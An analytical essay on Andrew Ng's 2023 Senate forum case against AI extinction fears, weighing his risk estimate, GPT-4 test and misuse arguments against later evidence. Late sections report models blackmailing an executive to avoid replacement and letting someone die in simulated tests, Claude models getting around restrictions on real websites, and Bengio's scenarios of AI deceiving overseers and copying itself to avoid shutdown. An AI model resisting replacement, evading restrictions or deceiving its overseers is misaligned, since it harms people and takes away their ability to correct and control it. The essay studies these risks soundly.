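# Andrew Ng's Case Against AI Extinction Fears and Licensing at the Senate AI Insight Forum

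## The Senate forum of December 2023 and Ng's part in it

In December 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the United States Senate that he saw no plausible way for artificial intelligence to lead to human extinction. He also argued that burdensome rules on AI development or open-source software would hamper innovation and entrench the big technology companies. He made both arguments in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which he submitted to a closed meeting on the long-term risks of AI. Several other guests held nearly the opposite view.

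Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and Coursera, an online course company. He later founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI and publishes his newsletter, The Batch. He is also managing general partner of AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies, so he has a business interest in small firms having cheap access to capable models they can build on.

### A closed meeting

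Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023, arguing that ordinary committee hearings would not be enough. He and three colleagues, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, held nine forums that autumn. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) kept a running record of who attended and what they recalled. The eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", took place on the morning of 6 December 2023, with seventeen guests. The first hour covered long-term risks and the second covered possible solutions, which allowed an average of about seven minutes per guest, less whatever time the senators used.

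Schumer began by asking each guest for a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less. AI researchers use "p(doom)" as slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, answered somewhere in the double digits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question, arguing that people will decide how AI turns out, unlike the weather. Russell told Miller afterwards that several guests had put the figure at zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in the matter. Miller names none of them, so the account doesn't show what Ng answered. The guests' financial interest may also be a result of their views rather than the cause, since people who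 already think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it.

*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) explains that the organisers had asked for written statements of up to five pages in advance. It is dated 29 November, a week before the meeting. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen of the seventeen guests. The statements show what each guest wanted the senators to read, but not how anyone replied when challenged. The Senate published no transcript, so the only accounts of the discussion are the recollections of those who talked to reporters and Ng's brief remark that the dialogue was "rousing". Any comparison of Ng's arguments with Russell's therefore relies on two papers prepared separately.

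Attendees told Miller that people in the room quickly dismissed the theory that talk of AI risk is a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving established companies instead of the public. Ng had made a version of that argument in his statement. The dismissal is weak evidence either way, because Miller does not report who raised the theory or what the answer was, and because the guests included senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most to gain if it were true.

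### Who argued what

The written statements deal with both misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend, and misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm. A guest could worry a good deal about one and hardly at all about the other, as Ng did.

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was among the most worried about misalignment. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) warned that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced system reliably follow its developers' intent, and that humanity could lose control of one. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) described the problem as how to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves. Bourgon went furthest, calling human extinction the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human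 AI before solving alignment, but granted that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat. This matters for Ng's case because evidence that current models behave well does not contradict a warning about their successors.

All three wanted developers to meet some official requirement before going ahead. Licensing here means requiring a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Bourgon proposed a new federal office with the power to license the most advanced development. Bengio wanted developers to prove their systems safe before full training, as drug companies must prove a new medicine safe, and Russell wanted proof before release. Their proposals also covered open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. Ng and most others in 2023 called these "open source". Bengio thought a regulator, rather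 than a company's chief executive, should decide whether to release a very powerful model this way. Russell would have required every copy to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. The licensing and open-source rules Ng attacked were therefore proposals that other guests had brought.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was Ng's nearest ally. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) described "AI doomerism" as a threat in itself, based on little or no data, and predicted that large incumbents would exploit licensing to sideline startups. He also asserted, without citing research, that industry had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model produces a given output. This is the weakest passage in the sceptics' papers. Russell wrote on the same day that the insides of these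 models are largely impossible to understand.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was a more cautious sceptic. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) compared fear of "God-like AI" to the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. But Omaar accepted that policymakers cannot tell which experts are right and will have to contend with the risk. Omaar suggested an institute to watch for the arrival of human-level AI, much as astronomers listen for signals from other civilisations.

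Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, wanted Congress to start with the harms AI was already causing, such as racially biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) argued that laws against those harms would also create the testing and reporting needed to spot new dangers. Haven added that a system can do exactly what its developer wants and still serve a bad purpose, which the dispute over misalignment tends to overlook.

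Ng shared Haven's worry about distraction and Casado's about open source, but he did not oppose regulation as such. He asked for rules on particular applications, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, and for greater transparency from companies whose products reach very large numbers of people. He also wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy so their staff could estimate how likely various catastrophes are. The complaint that talk of doom distracts from nearer problems, or protects bigger companies, was already familiar in Washington. Axios called it "a common thread" in its reporting before the forum.

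### What Schumer made of it

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) told the guests that the aim was to discuss the risks soberly and decide what guardrails, if any, the country needed, and "not to cause panic". He called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", not as harmless as electricity but, in most applications, less dangerous than nuclear power. He asked everyone to drop the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. Ng's paper had already likened AI to electricity in its first paragraph, and it used a comparison with electric motors for much of its case against regulating large models.

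Afterwards Schumer told reporters that the panellists had approached the subject more calmly than other experts who had spoken out, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Young said it would be too easy to sort risks into "doomsday" and "not doomsday", and that Congress needed a way to measure the gradations in between. This was close to what Ng had asked for. Attendees described a clear divide over how large the risks were.

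That divide is hard to find in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), which lists four points on which Schumer thought everyone could agree. One was that competition from open-source developers could help make AI safer, provided the leading companies took a more open approach themselves. Another was that alignment research is "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems", and that the federal government should support it. Ng could have welcomed the point about open source, but in the point about alignment Schumer took for granted a danger that Ng had told the senators he could not see. Schumer also called for enforceable guardrails but did not mention licences.

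### How Ng came to the question

Ng's doubts about AI risk predated ChatGPT. In 2015 he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, recalled the remark in its newsletter when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, began to warn about AI in 2023.

The same nonprofit drew Ng back to the subject. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short on purpose. In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that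 they wanted to open up discussion. Because it is so short, the statement does not include an explanation of how extinction would happen, a probability or a policy.

Ng replied in The Batch on 7 June 2023 with a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*. He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that AI posed risks of bias, inaccurate output, lost jobs and concentrated power. He pointed to earlier panics over new technology, including a belief that elevators caused brain fever. He also said he felt an "ethical responsibility" to keep an open mind, and he promised to speak to people who took the extinction risk seriously and report what he found.

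Hinton was one of the first. The two men recorded a conversation that June, which Analytics India Magazine summarised in *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*. They agreed that AI researchers needed something like the consensus among climate scientists, because policymakers can pick whichever opinion suits them when researchers disagree. They also discussed whether chatbots understand what they write. Hinton held that predicting the next word through complex interactions between learned features amounts to understanding. Neither point explains how AI might kill everyone, which was the question Ng had set out to answer. But the question of understanding is indirectly relevant, because researchers who disagree about what these systems understand will probably also disagree about what later ones could do.

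Ng described his consultations in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter published in The Batch on 25 October 2023. The people he had consulted worried that someone would use AI to build a bioweapon, or that an AI system would inadvertently drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. He found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not disprove this, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out. In the same letter, he accused lobbyists for large companies of using the fear to win licensing rules. He also made this accusation that month in an interview covered by SiliconANGLE (2023), to which Hinton replied publicly.

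Ng's account of several months of conversations is thin. He did not name the people he had spoken to or set out anyone's argument in steps, so a reader cannot judge whether their arguments were vague or his summary made them seem so. His complaint fits the one-sentence statement of May better than it fits what the worried guests wrote for the Senate. Bengio, for instance, described three ways an AI system could end up with harmful goals. A person might order it to preserve itself above all else, training might fail to instil the goals that developers want, or the system might come to treat reward as an end in itself and seize control of its source. Bengio did not give a probability for any of them, so Ng's complaint is right on that narrower point.

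### The Senate statement and the Batch letter

Ng reused much of his October letter in the Senate statement, including the mention of aliens, with some changes for the new audience. In October he had listed three groups that stood to gain from spreading fear: individuals seeking attention, nonprofits raising funds, and legislators who could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. In the Senate statement he put large companies first and omitted legislators. He also referred only to "students" put off by talk of extinction, whom he had identified in October as high-school pupils taking courses from Kira Learning, a company in AI Fund's portfolio.

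Ng's firm AI Fund republished the Senate statement on 11 December 2023. His letter about the forum, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, appeared in his newsletter, The Batch, the week after the meeting. Ng gave the senators a rough calculation that put the chance of one extinction scenario, an AI takeover within a century, at one in ten million. The letter instead describes an experiment in which he gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war and failed to trick the model into using it. Only the Senate statement includes the motor comparison and the list of who profits from fear.

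In the letter, Ng was also warmer towards government and a little more open to the idea of danger. He wrote that he was grateful that smart people in Washington were paying attention, though lobbying and regulatory capture still made him nervous. He named deliberate misuse, above all for a bioweapon attack, as the main doomsday risk that deserved more study. He also allowed that if models proved to reveal secret or hard-to-find information, developers might have reason to keep it out of the training data.

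Evidence can bear on several of the claims Ng made in the two texts. He held that the chance of a misaligned AI wiping out humanity is vanishingly small, partly because today's models have already learned to obey the law and avoid harm. He also held that AI gives only marginal help to someone building a bioweapon, and that defenders benefit more than attackers when AI makes software flaws easier to find. On policy, he argued that governments should regulate applications and not the underlying models, which rules out any compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model. He also argued that large companies encourage fear of extinction to win licensing rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

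## Could AI cause human extinction? Ng's estimate and the replies

Before giving the senators his own estimate, Ng repeated his complaint that most arguments for extinction come down to "it could happen". Nobody can disprove that, as he said, but the worried guests only needed the probability to be high enough to act on, and people can argue about a probability without proof, as Ng then did. His comparison with hostile aliens is also weaker than it looks, because nobody on Earth is building aliens, whereas Bengio told the same forum that technology companies were racing to build AI that matches or surpasses people at most knowledge work.

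Bengio conceded part of Ng's complaint, writing that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a lab. He still thought, based on all the academic work he knew of, that catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

Ng also had a psychological explanation for the experts' high estimates. He quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who observed that people asked how likely a tsunami is to hit California will picture tsunamis and then overestimate the chance. Ng argued that if the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.0001%, someone asked to guess would probably give a higher figure. He therefore saw little value in averaging the opinions of AI scientists.

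One survey gives Ng some support. Fortune (2026) reported that machine learning researchers polled by AI Impacts in 2022 typically gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that humans lose control of AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Chance may explain some of the gap, but the more vivid description may also have raised the estimates.

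This is a reason to distrust the experts' figures, but it doesn't show that the risk is tiny. Nobody can check those figures against a record of past AI takeovers, the way geologists can check people's guesses about tsunamis against past ones.

### Three guesses multiplied

Ng's alternative was a Fermi estimate, which multiplies together the guessed probabilities of each step to a catastrophe. In his example, the first step is for one of the world's top AI systems to go rogue by adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity. A system asked to reduce carbon emissions, for example, might try to do so by removing people. Ng put the probability of this first step at less than 0.1%, because today's systems have already learned that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.

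Other leading AI systems then have to miss the rogue one or fail to stop it. Ng put that at less than 1%, since companies, universities and society were getting better at identifying AI risks. Finally, the rogue system needs the means to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons or the skill to manipulate people into using them. Ng also put this at less than 1%, because of the safeguards around such weapons. The product of his estimates is 1 in 10 million over a century.

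He introduced these steps as "a plausible scenario", although he had told the senators on an earlier page that he saw no plausible path to extinction. He called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable, so the exact figure is an illustration. But he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small" regardless. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, repeated the figure as Ng's odds of AI causing human extinction, without saying that it was hypothetical or that it covered a single scenario.

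Multiplying the guesses is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance that A, B and C all happen is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Ng's wording allows for this, but he supported his second guess by citing society's general progress in spotting AI risks, which doesn't account for the first step having happened. If a leading system has gone rogue, its developer's tests have probably failed, and rival systems trained in much the same way may have the same fault. Bengio thought that such a system might even form coalitions with other AIs. A system that escapes notice also has more time to acquire weapons, which makes the third step more likely.

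Bengio shared some of Ng's confidence in the second step. He proposed several non-profit labs spread across democracies, partly so that if one lab's AI went rogue, the others could help defend against it. But Bengio thought governments still had to build this defence, while Ng assumed that something like it would work at least 99 times in 100.

The first guess is a stronger claim than it looks, because it covers every leading system for a hundred years. Suppose companies release ten such systems a year, or a thousand in a century. To keep the chance that any of them goes rogue at 0.1%, each one's chance would have to average about one in a million.

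The calculation also leaves out other routes to disaster. In one that Bengio described, organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper and their competitors are doing the same, until people no longer check what it does. No single system has to rebel for this to happen. Each extra route adds to the total risk. Ng accepted that other scenarios needed similar estimates, so the omission is not really an error, but his result should not be quoted as the risk from AI as a whole.

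Ng then told the senators that, at 1 in 10 million per century, this cause would take about a billion years to wipe out humanity. The arithmetic is correct only if the risk stays the same in every century. AI is changing quickly, and the people who fear it mostly fear the period when it first overtakes humans, whose risk can't be judged from an average over a billion years.

The first row of the table shows Ng's guesses for his three steps. The other two rows keep the steps but change the guesses. They are illustrations, not anyone's forecast.

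| | A leading AI goes rogue | Other AIs fail to stop it | It gains the means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's guesses | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Weaker defences | 0.1% | 30% | 30% | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Weaker defences and less reliable AI | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0.9%, or about 1 in 110 |

The last result is 90,000 times the first, although the method is the same throughout. The dispute is therefore about the inputs, and Ng gave a sentence or two of reasoning for each.

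A reader can also think Ng is probably right and still reach a much higher estimate, because believing the risk is as small as 1 in 10 million requires being almost certain of the guesses behind that figure. If a senator gives the first row a 90% chance of being correct and the last row a 10% chance, the senator's overall estimate is about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100, and almost all of it comes from the last row. Even a 1 in 90,000 chance that the last row is right would double Ng's figure.

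### The nuclear war test

Ng also supported the first guess with an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war. A function is an action that the user supplies and the model can trigger. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng wrote that he asked GPT-4 to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and told it that humans were their biggest cause. He tried many variations of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

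This is good evidence against one old fear, that a machine will follow a badly worded instruction literally, whatever the consequences. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. By default, GPT-4 treated a request for lower emissions roughly as a sensible person would.

But the test can't support a number as small as Ng's. He didn't report how many attempts he made. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent attempts, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A hundred clean attempts could not rule out a rate of up to about 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000. Even then, the result would apply only to GPT-4 and to prompts like Ng's, not to every leading system of the next hundred years.

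The test was also easy, because the harmful option was very obvious and GPT-4 had nothing of its own at stake. A model might refuse because it is disposed to avoid harming people, because it has learned to avoid anything that looks alarming, or because it recognises a test. Ng's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference would matter a great deal in a more capable system that worked for long periods without supervision.

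Critics usually reply to Ng's point about what models know by saying that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. A con artist, for example, understands his victims' wishes very well but doesn't want to fulfill them. Greater intelligence should improve a system's understanding without necessarily improving its goals. Russell argued that language models probably acquire human-like objectives by imitating people, but that nobody can determine what those objectives are or when they might affect the models' behavior.

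Ng could answer that developers don't rely on understanding alone. In a postscript to his letter, he explained reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, software learns to predict the ratings, and developers tune the model to score well. This trains a model to behave well regardless of what it knows. But Bengio's worry about systems that treat reward as an end in itself applies to this kind of training, since rewarding good behaviour doesn't reveal which goal a model has learned. Bengio also noted that researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer questions without its usual constraints. Both men would have expected GPT-4 to pass the nuclear war test, so its success does little to settle their disagreement.

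### How people might lose control

Bourgon, Bengio and Russell were not answering Ng in their statements to the forum, but their arguments bear on each of his three steps.

Bourgon said that when scientists automate a mental task, computers usually overtake people quickly and stay ahead, as they did in chess. He expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power. He argued that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, because developers grow AI through training and don't really understand the result. Finally, he compared AI to humans, who have caused a mass extinction of other species over the past 10,000 years because their goals conflicted with those species' interests, not out of hostility.

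This argument is better than "it could happen" because it gives a mechanism. But the comparison is imperfect, because humans create AI, train it on human writing and test it before release, and other species did none of this with humans. Bourgon thought that developers understood too little for any of this to be reassuring, but his claim that extinction was the most likely outcome depended on MIRI's own assessment that alignment was nowhere near solved. He gave no probability for any step.

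Bengio said a system with harmful goals could gain people's trust, acquire resources and deceive decision-makers. To avoid being shut down, it might copy itself across the world like a computer worm and insert security holes into communication networks and financial systems. He also answered the common suggestion to simply unplug a dangerous AI, saying its developers might be unwilling to if it were bringing them enough short-term benefits.

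Ng was thinking mainly of nuclear weapons as the means of extinction. Russell pointed out that AI systems can do a lot of damage without a body or built-in weapons, because they can already send email, buy goods and services online and hire people to carry out tasks. This makes Ng's third guess look too dependent on the safeguards around nuclear weapons. But Ng was right that extinction means killing everyone, which is much harder than causing even an enormous disaster. None of the three statements explained in detail how an AI would do this.

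Ng and Russell used almost the same example. Russell wrote that social media systems that maximise clicks learn to manipulate people and polarise societies. Ng told the senators that YouTube's recommendation engine, tuned to maximise engagement, had amplified hateful content for years without YouTube's employees being broadly aware of it. He concluded that big platforms need more transparency. The YouTube case is also a small, non-lethal example of software doing harm that its makers neither wanted nor noticed, which is roughly what the first two steps of his estimate require.

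Zvi Mowshowitz did criticise Ng by name that December in the weekly newsletter *AI #43*, though it is unclear which of Ng's remarks prompted it. Mowshowitz objected to Ng asking why people should worry about "hypothetical" problems instead of present ones. Highly advanced AI does not exist yet, so any problem it might cause would be hypothetical. The newsletter also quoted Nora Belrose, who made a similar complaint and noted that the same reasoning would count against preventing climate change, though Belrose put the chance of humans staying alive and in control at 99%. Mowshowitz also recommended a response by Steven Byrnes that used the risk of nuclear war to illustrate the fallacy. These are fair objections to the idea that future risks can wait, but they do not address the Fermi estimate.

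### Misbehaviour since 2023

Researchers have since run harder tests than Ng's. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, tested models from several companies in simulated workplaces where they could read and send email. The researchers created a conflict, for instance by letting a model discover that an executive planned to replace it. Some models resorted to blackmail. In one deliberately extreme scenario, some cancelled an emergency alert and left a trapped executive to die.

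Like Ng, the researchers gave a model a goal and a way to hurt people, but they got a different result. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were unethical and went ahead anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing the rules is enough. However, the researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few good options, and Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. The results show that some models could act this way under pressure, but they don't measure how often models would do so in an ordinary office.

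Bengio's public warnings also began to focus more on self-preservation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported Bengio's fear that companies racing for dominance would create machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported misbehaviour outside simulations. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

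None of these models was trying to wipe out humanity, and a model that evades a restriction to finish a task is very different from Ng's rogue AI. Still, Ng set his first guess so low because he thought models had already learned to avoid harm and would do so. These findings weaken that reason and suggest that the guess should probably be higher, but don't show by how much.

Some sceptics accept that AI agents are misbehaving but still reject the fear of extinction. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport discussed an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Newport took it as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and thought such harms were entirely avoidable.

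### The argument of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) explained that his main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities. He expected this to produce superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. If one system became that much more capable than the others, they would be unlikely to stop it, and both of Ng's later guesses would be much too low.

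Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and thought Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, warned of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, which made his warning more striking.

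Ng answered in a Bloomberg TV interview on 17 September. Constantin quoted him as calling such warnings "much more science fiction than science". Ng again accused the industry of stoking fear for its own benefit.

Hubinger's figure is at least a million times the one in Ng's Senate statement, and it covers a decade instead of a century. Getting 10% from Ng's scenario would require multiplying each of his three guesses by a hundred. A leading AI would then have a 10% chance of going rogue, and it would be certain that nothing stops it and that it finds the means to kill everyone. Hubinger may have had other scenarios in mind as well, which would make 10% easier to reach.

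These percentages are also less precise than they sound. Axios noted that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People also don't always mean the same outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that leave most people alive. Ng's old objection to relying on expert opinion therefore still has some merit. But calling the risk "science fiction" is not an estimate of it, and his own three guesses were also expert opinion.

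The size of the reaction to Coxon's warning does not help to decide who is right either. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that researchers had given similar warnings several times since 2023, but Coxon's drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg suggested that this was partly an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This is close to the bias Ng described to the senators, but a cascade can spread true warnings just as easily.

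## Bioweapons and cyberattacks: Ng's view of deliberate misuse

Ng did not deny every catastrophic risk. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, he wanted people to study deliberate misuse by a lone individual, a terrorist group or a state. His point that models have learned to obey the law is less reassuring about this kind of misuse. Ng told the senators that today's AI is good at avoiding accidental harms, "as opposed to malicious, expert adversary directed harms". He also recommended step-by-step estimates for bioweapons and cyberattacks, like the one he made for an AI takeover, but did not offer any.

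### Olympic medals and Amdahl's law

Ng argued that AI could offer suggestions to someone who wanted a bioweapon, but the lab work and experiments would still be hard. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He compared the problem to winning an Olympic medal. ChatGPT will suggest finding a good coach, picking the right sport and training hard, he wrote, but winning one remains very difficult.

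The comparison is a good reminder that advice is not skill. But athletes compete for a fixed number of medals against rivals who can read the same advice, while someone building a weapon only has to make it work. Better advice could therefore increase the number of people who succeed in building one, even if nearly everyone still fails.

In the Batch letter, Ng made a more exact version of the argument using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then for the whole job:

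speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Ng supposed that AI speeds up one step that takes 10% of the effort. If AI makes that step ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.10 times as fast (1/(0.9 + 0.01)). Even if the step takes no time, the whole job goes only about 1.11 times as fast (1/0.9), because the other 90% of the work remains.

The arithmetic is right, but the 10% is only an illustration. If AI could help with half the work, the limit would be 2, and at 90% it would be 10.

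A bigger problem is that the law measures time, while the worry is about people who could not have finished at all. A terrorist who needs eleven months instead of twelve is not much more dangerous. But suppose a project has five steps, and a novice who reaches any step has a 50% chance of completing it. The chance of finishing the project is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. If a tool raises the chance to 90% on two of the steps, the overall chance more than triples to 0.9² × 0.5³, or about 10%, even though the other three steps are no easier.

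There is still a limit, as Amdahl's law would suggest: even if the tool guaranteed success at those two steps, the other three would keep the overall chance down to 12.5%. But this limit depends on how often people fail at the steps that AI helps with, not on how long those steps take. Nine in ten people might fail at a step that takes a tenth of the effort, and a tool that got everyone past it would multiply the number of successes by ten. Ng's argument therefore works only if AI gives little help with the steps where people usually fail.

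### Ng's early warning and remedies

Ng also suggested a way to tell when bioweapons are becoming easier to build. Before AI lets a poorly funded terrorist group create dangerous organisms, he argued, it will probably let rich pharmaceutical companies create many new cures quickly and cheaply. Anyone can watch for these cures, but new medicines go through years of trials and weapons don't, so the cures might come too late to serve as a warning. And because the cures would be new inventions, they would be weak evidence of whether AI was helping someone copy an existing weapon.

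In his letter, Ng proposed making companies that manufacture biological organisms screen their customers more carefully. He also proposed keeping hard-to-get knowledge out of training data if AI turned out to reveal it. Screening fits his preference for regulating applications, since it works whether or not the customer used AI. A legal rule about training data would fit that preference less well, because it would apply to the model itself.

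Bengio told the same forum that an AI could be very dangerous with a single skill, such as designing a deadly virus that spreads easily. Ng could reply that design is only one step. Bengio did not estimate how hard the remaining steps would be, so his statement doesn't settle the point either.

He had firmer evidence that safeguards are fragile. People had removed the protections on Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, with little effort and for a few hundred dollars. Ng's idea of excluding dangerous knowledge should be harder to defeat, because removing a model's safeguards doesn't give it new knowledge. But a capable model might still work out some of what its developers had left out.

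### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with minimal lab experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use it along with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Participants worked without human guidance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

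Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (less likely than without AI) to 2.62 times.

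This is good evidence for Ng's view that the work remains hard even with AI. More than nine in ten people in both groups failed, even though they did not have to obtain materials or set up a lab. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This suggests that AI brought people closer to finishing, though it may not have helped with every step, since an early lead can carry over into later ones. Better models might get more people to the end.

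Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. AI has improved since mid-2025, and a novice with four hours of training in using it is very different from an expert with a well-equipped lab.

### Anthropic's thresholds for biological risk

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns existing weapons. The security company NeuralTrust describes it as meaningful help for people with a basic technical background. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold, as it had with the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 5.

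These classifications are partly precautionary. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to the model because it could not rule out dangerous help with such weapons. People in the novice trial could use Opus 4, but the AI group did not do significantly better. Treating a model as CB-1 therefore does not show that a novice could build a weapon with it.

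Anthropic's assessment of its most capable models is more troubling for Ng's argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later version explains that the company releases these models in two forms. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. In the *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Ng's point that lab work is difficult is least reassuring about these attackers, who may already have laboratories and trained staff.

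### Does AI favour cyber defenders?

Ng told the senators that if AI makes software vulnerabilities easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender". He pointed to open-source software, which anyone can inspect, and said developers fix its flaws quickly. He made an exception for unequal opponents, such as a state using advanced AI to attack a regional bank that lacked the same ability to find its own flaws. Ng thought the answer was to invest in AI defences and have government help spread good security practices.

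AI has made software flaws easier to find, but people have struggled to check and fix them as quickly. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. By late May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed about 91% of those, but the projects had received only 97 fixes. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Anthropic may not know of every fix, and some of the reports may have been recent. Still, these figures fit poorly with Ng's assumption that developers quickly fix the flaws people find.

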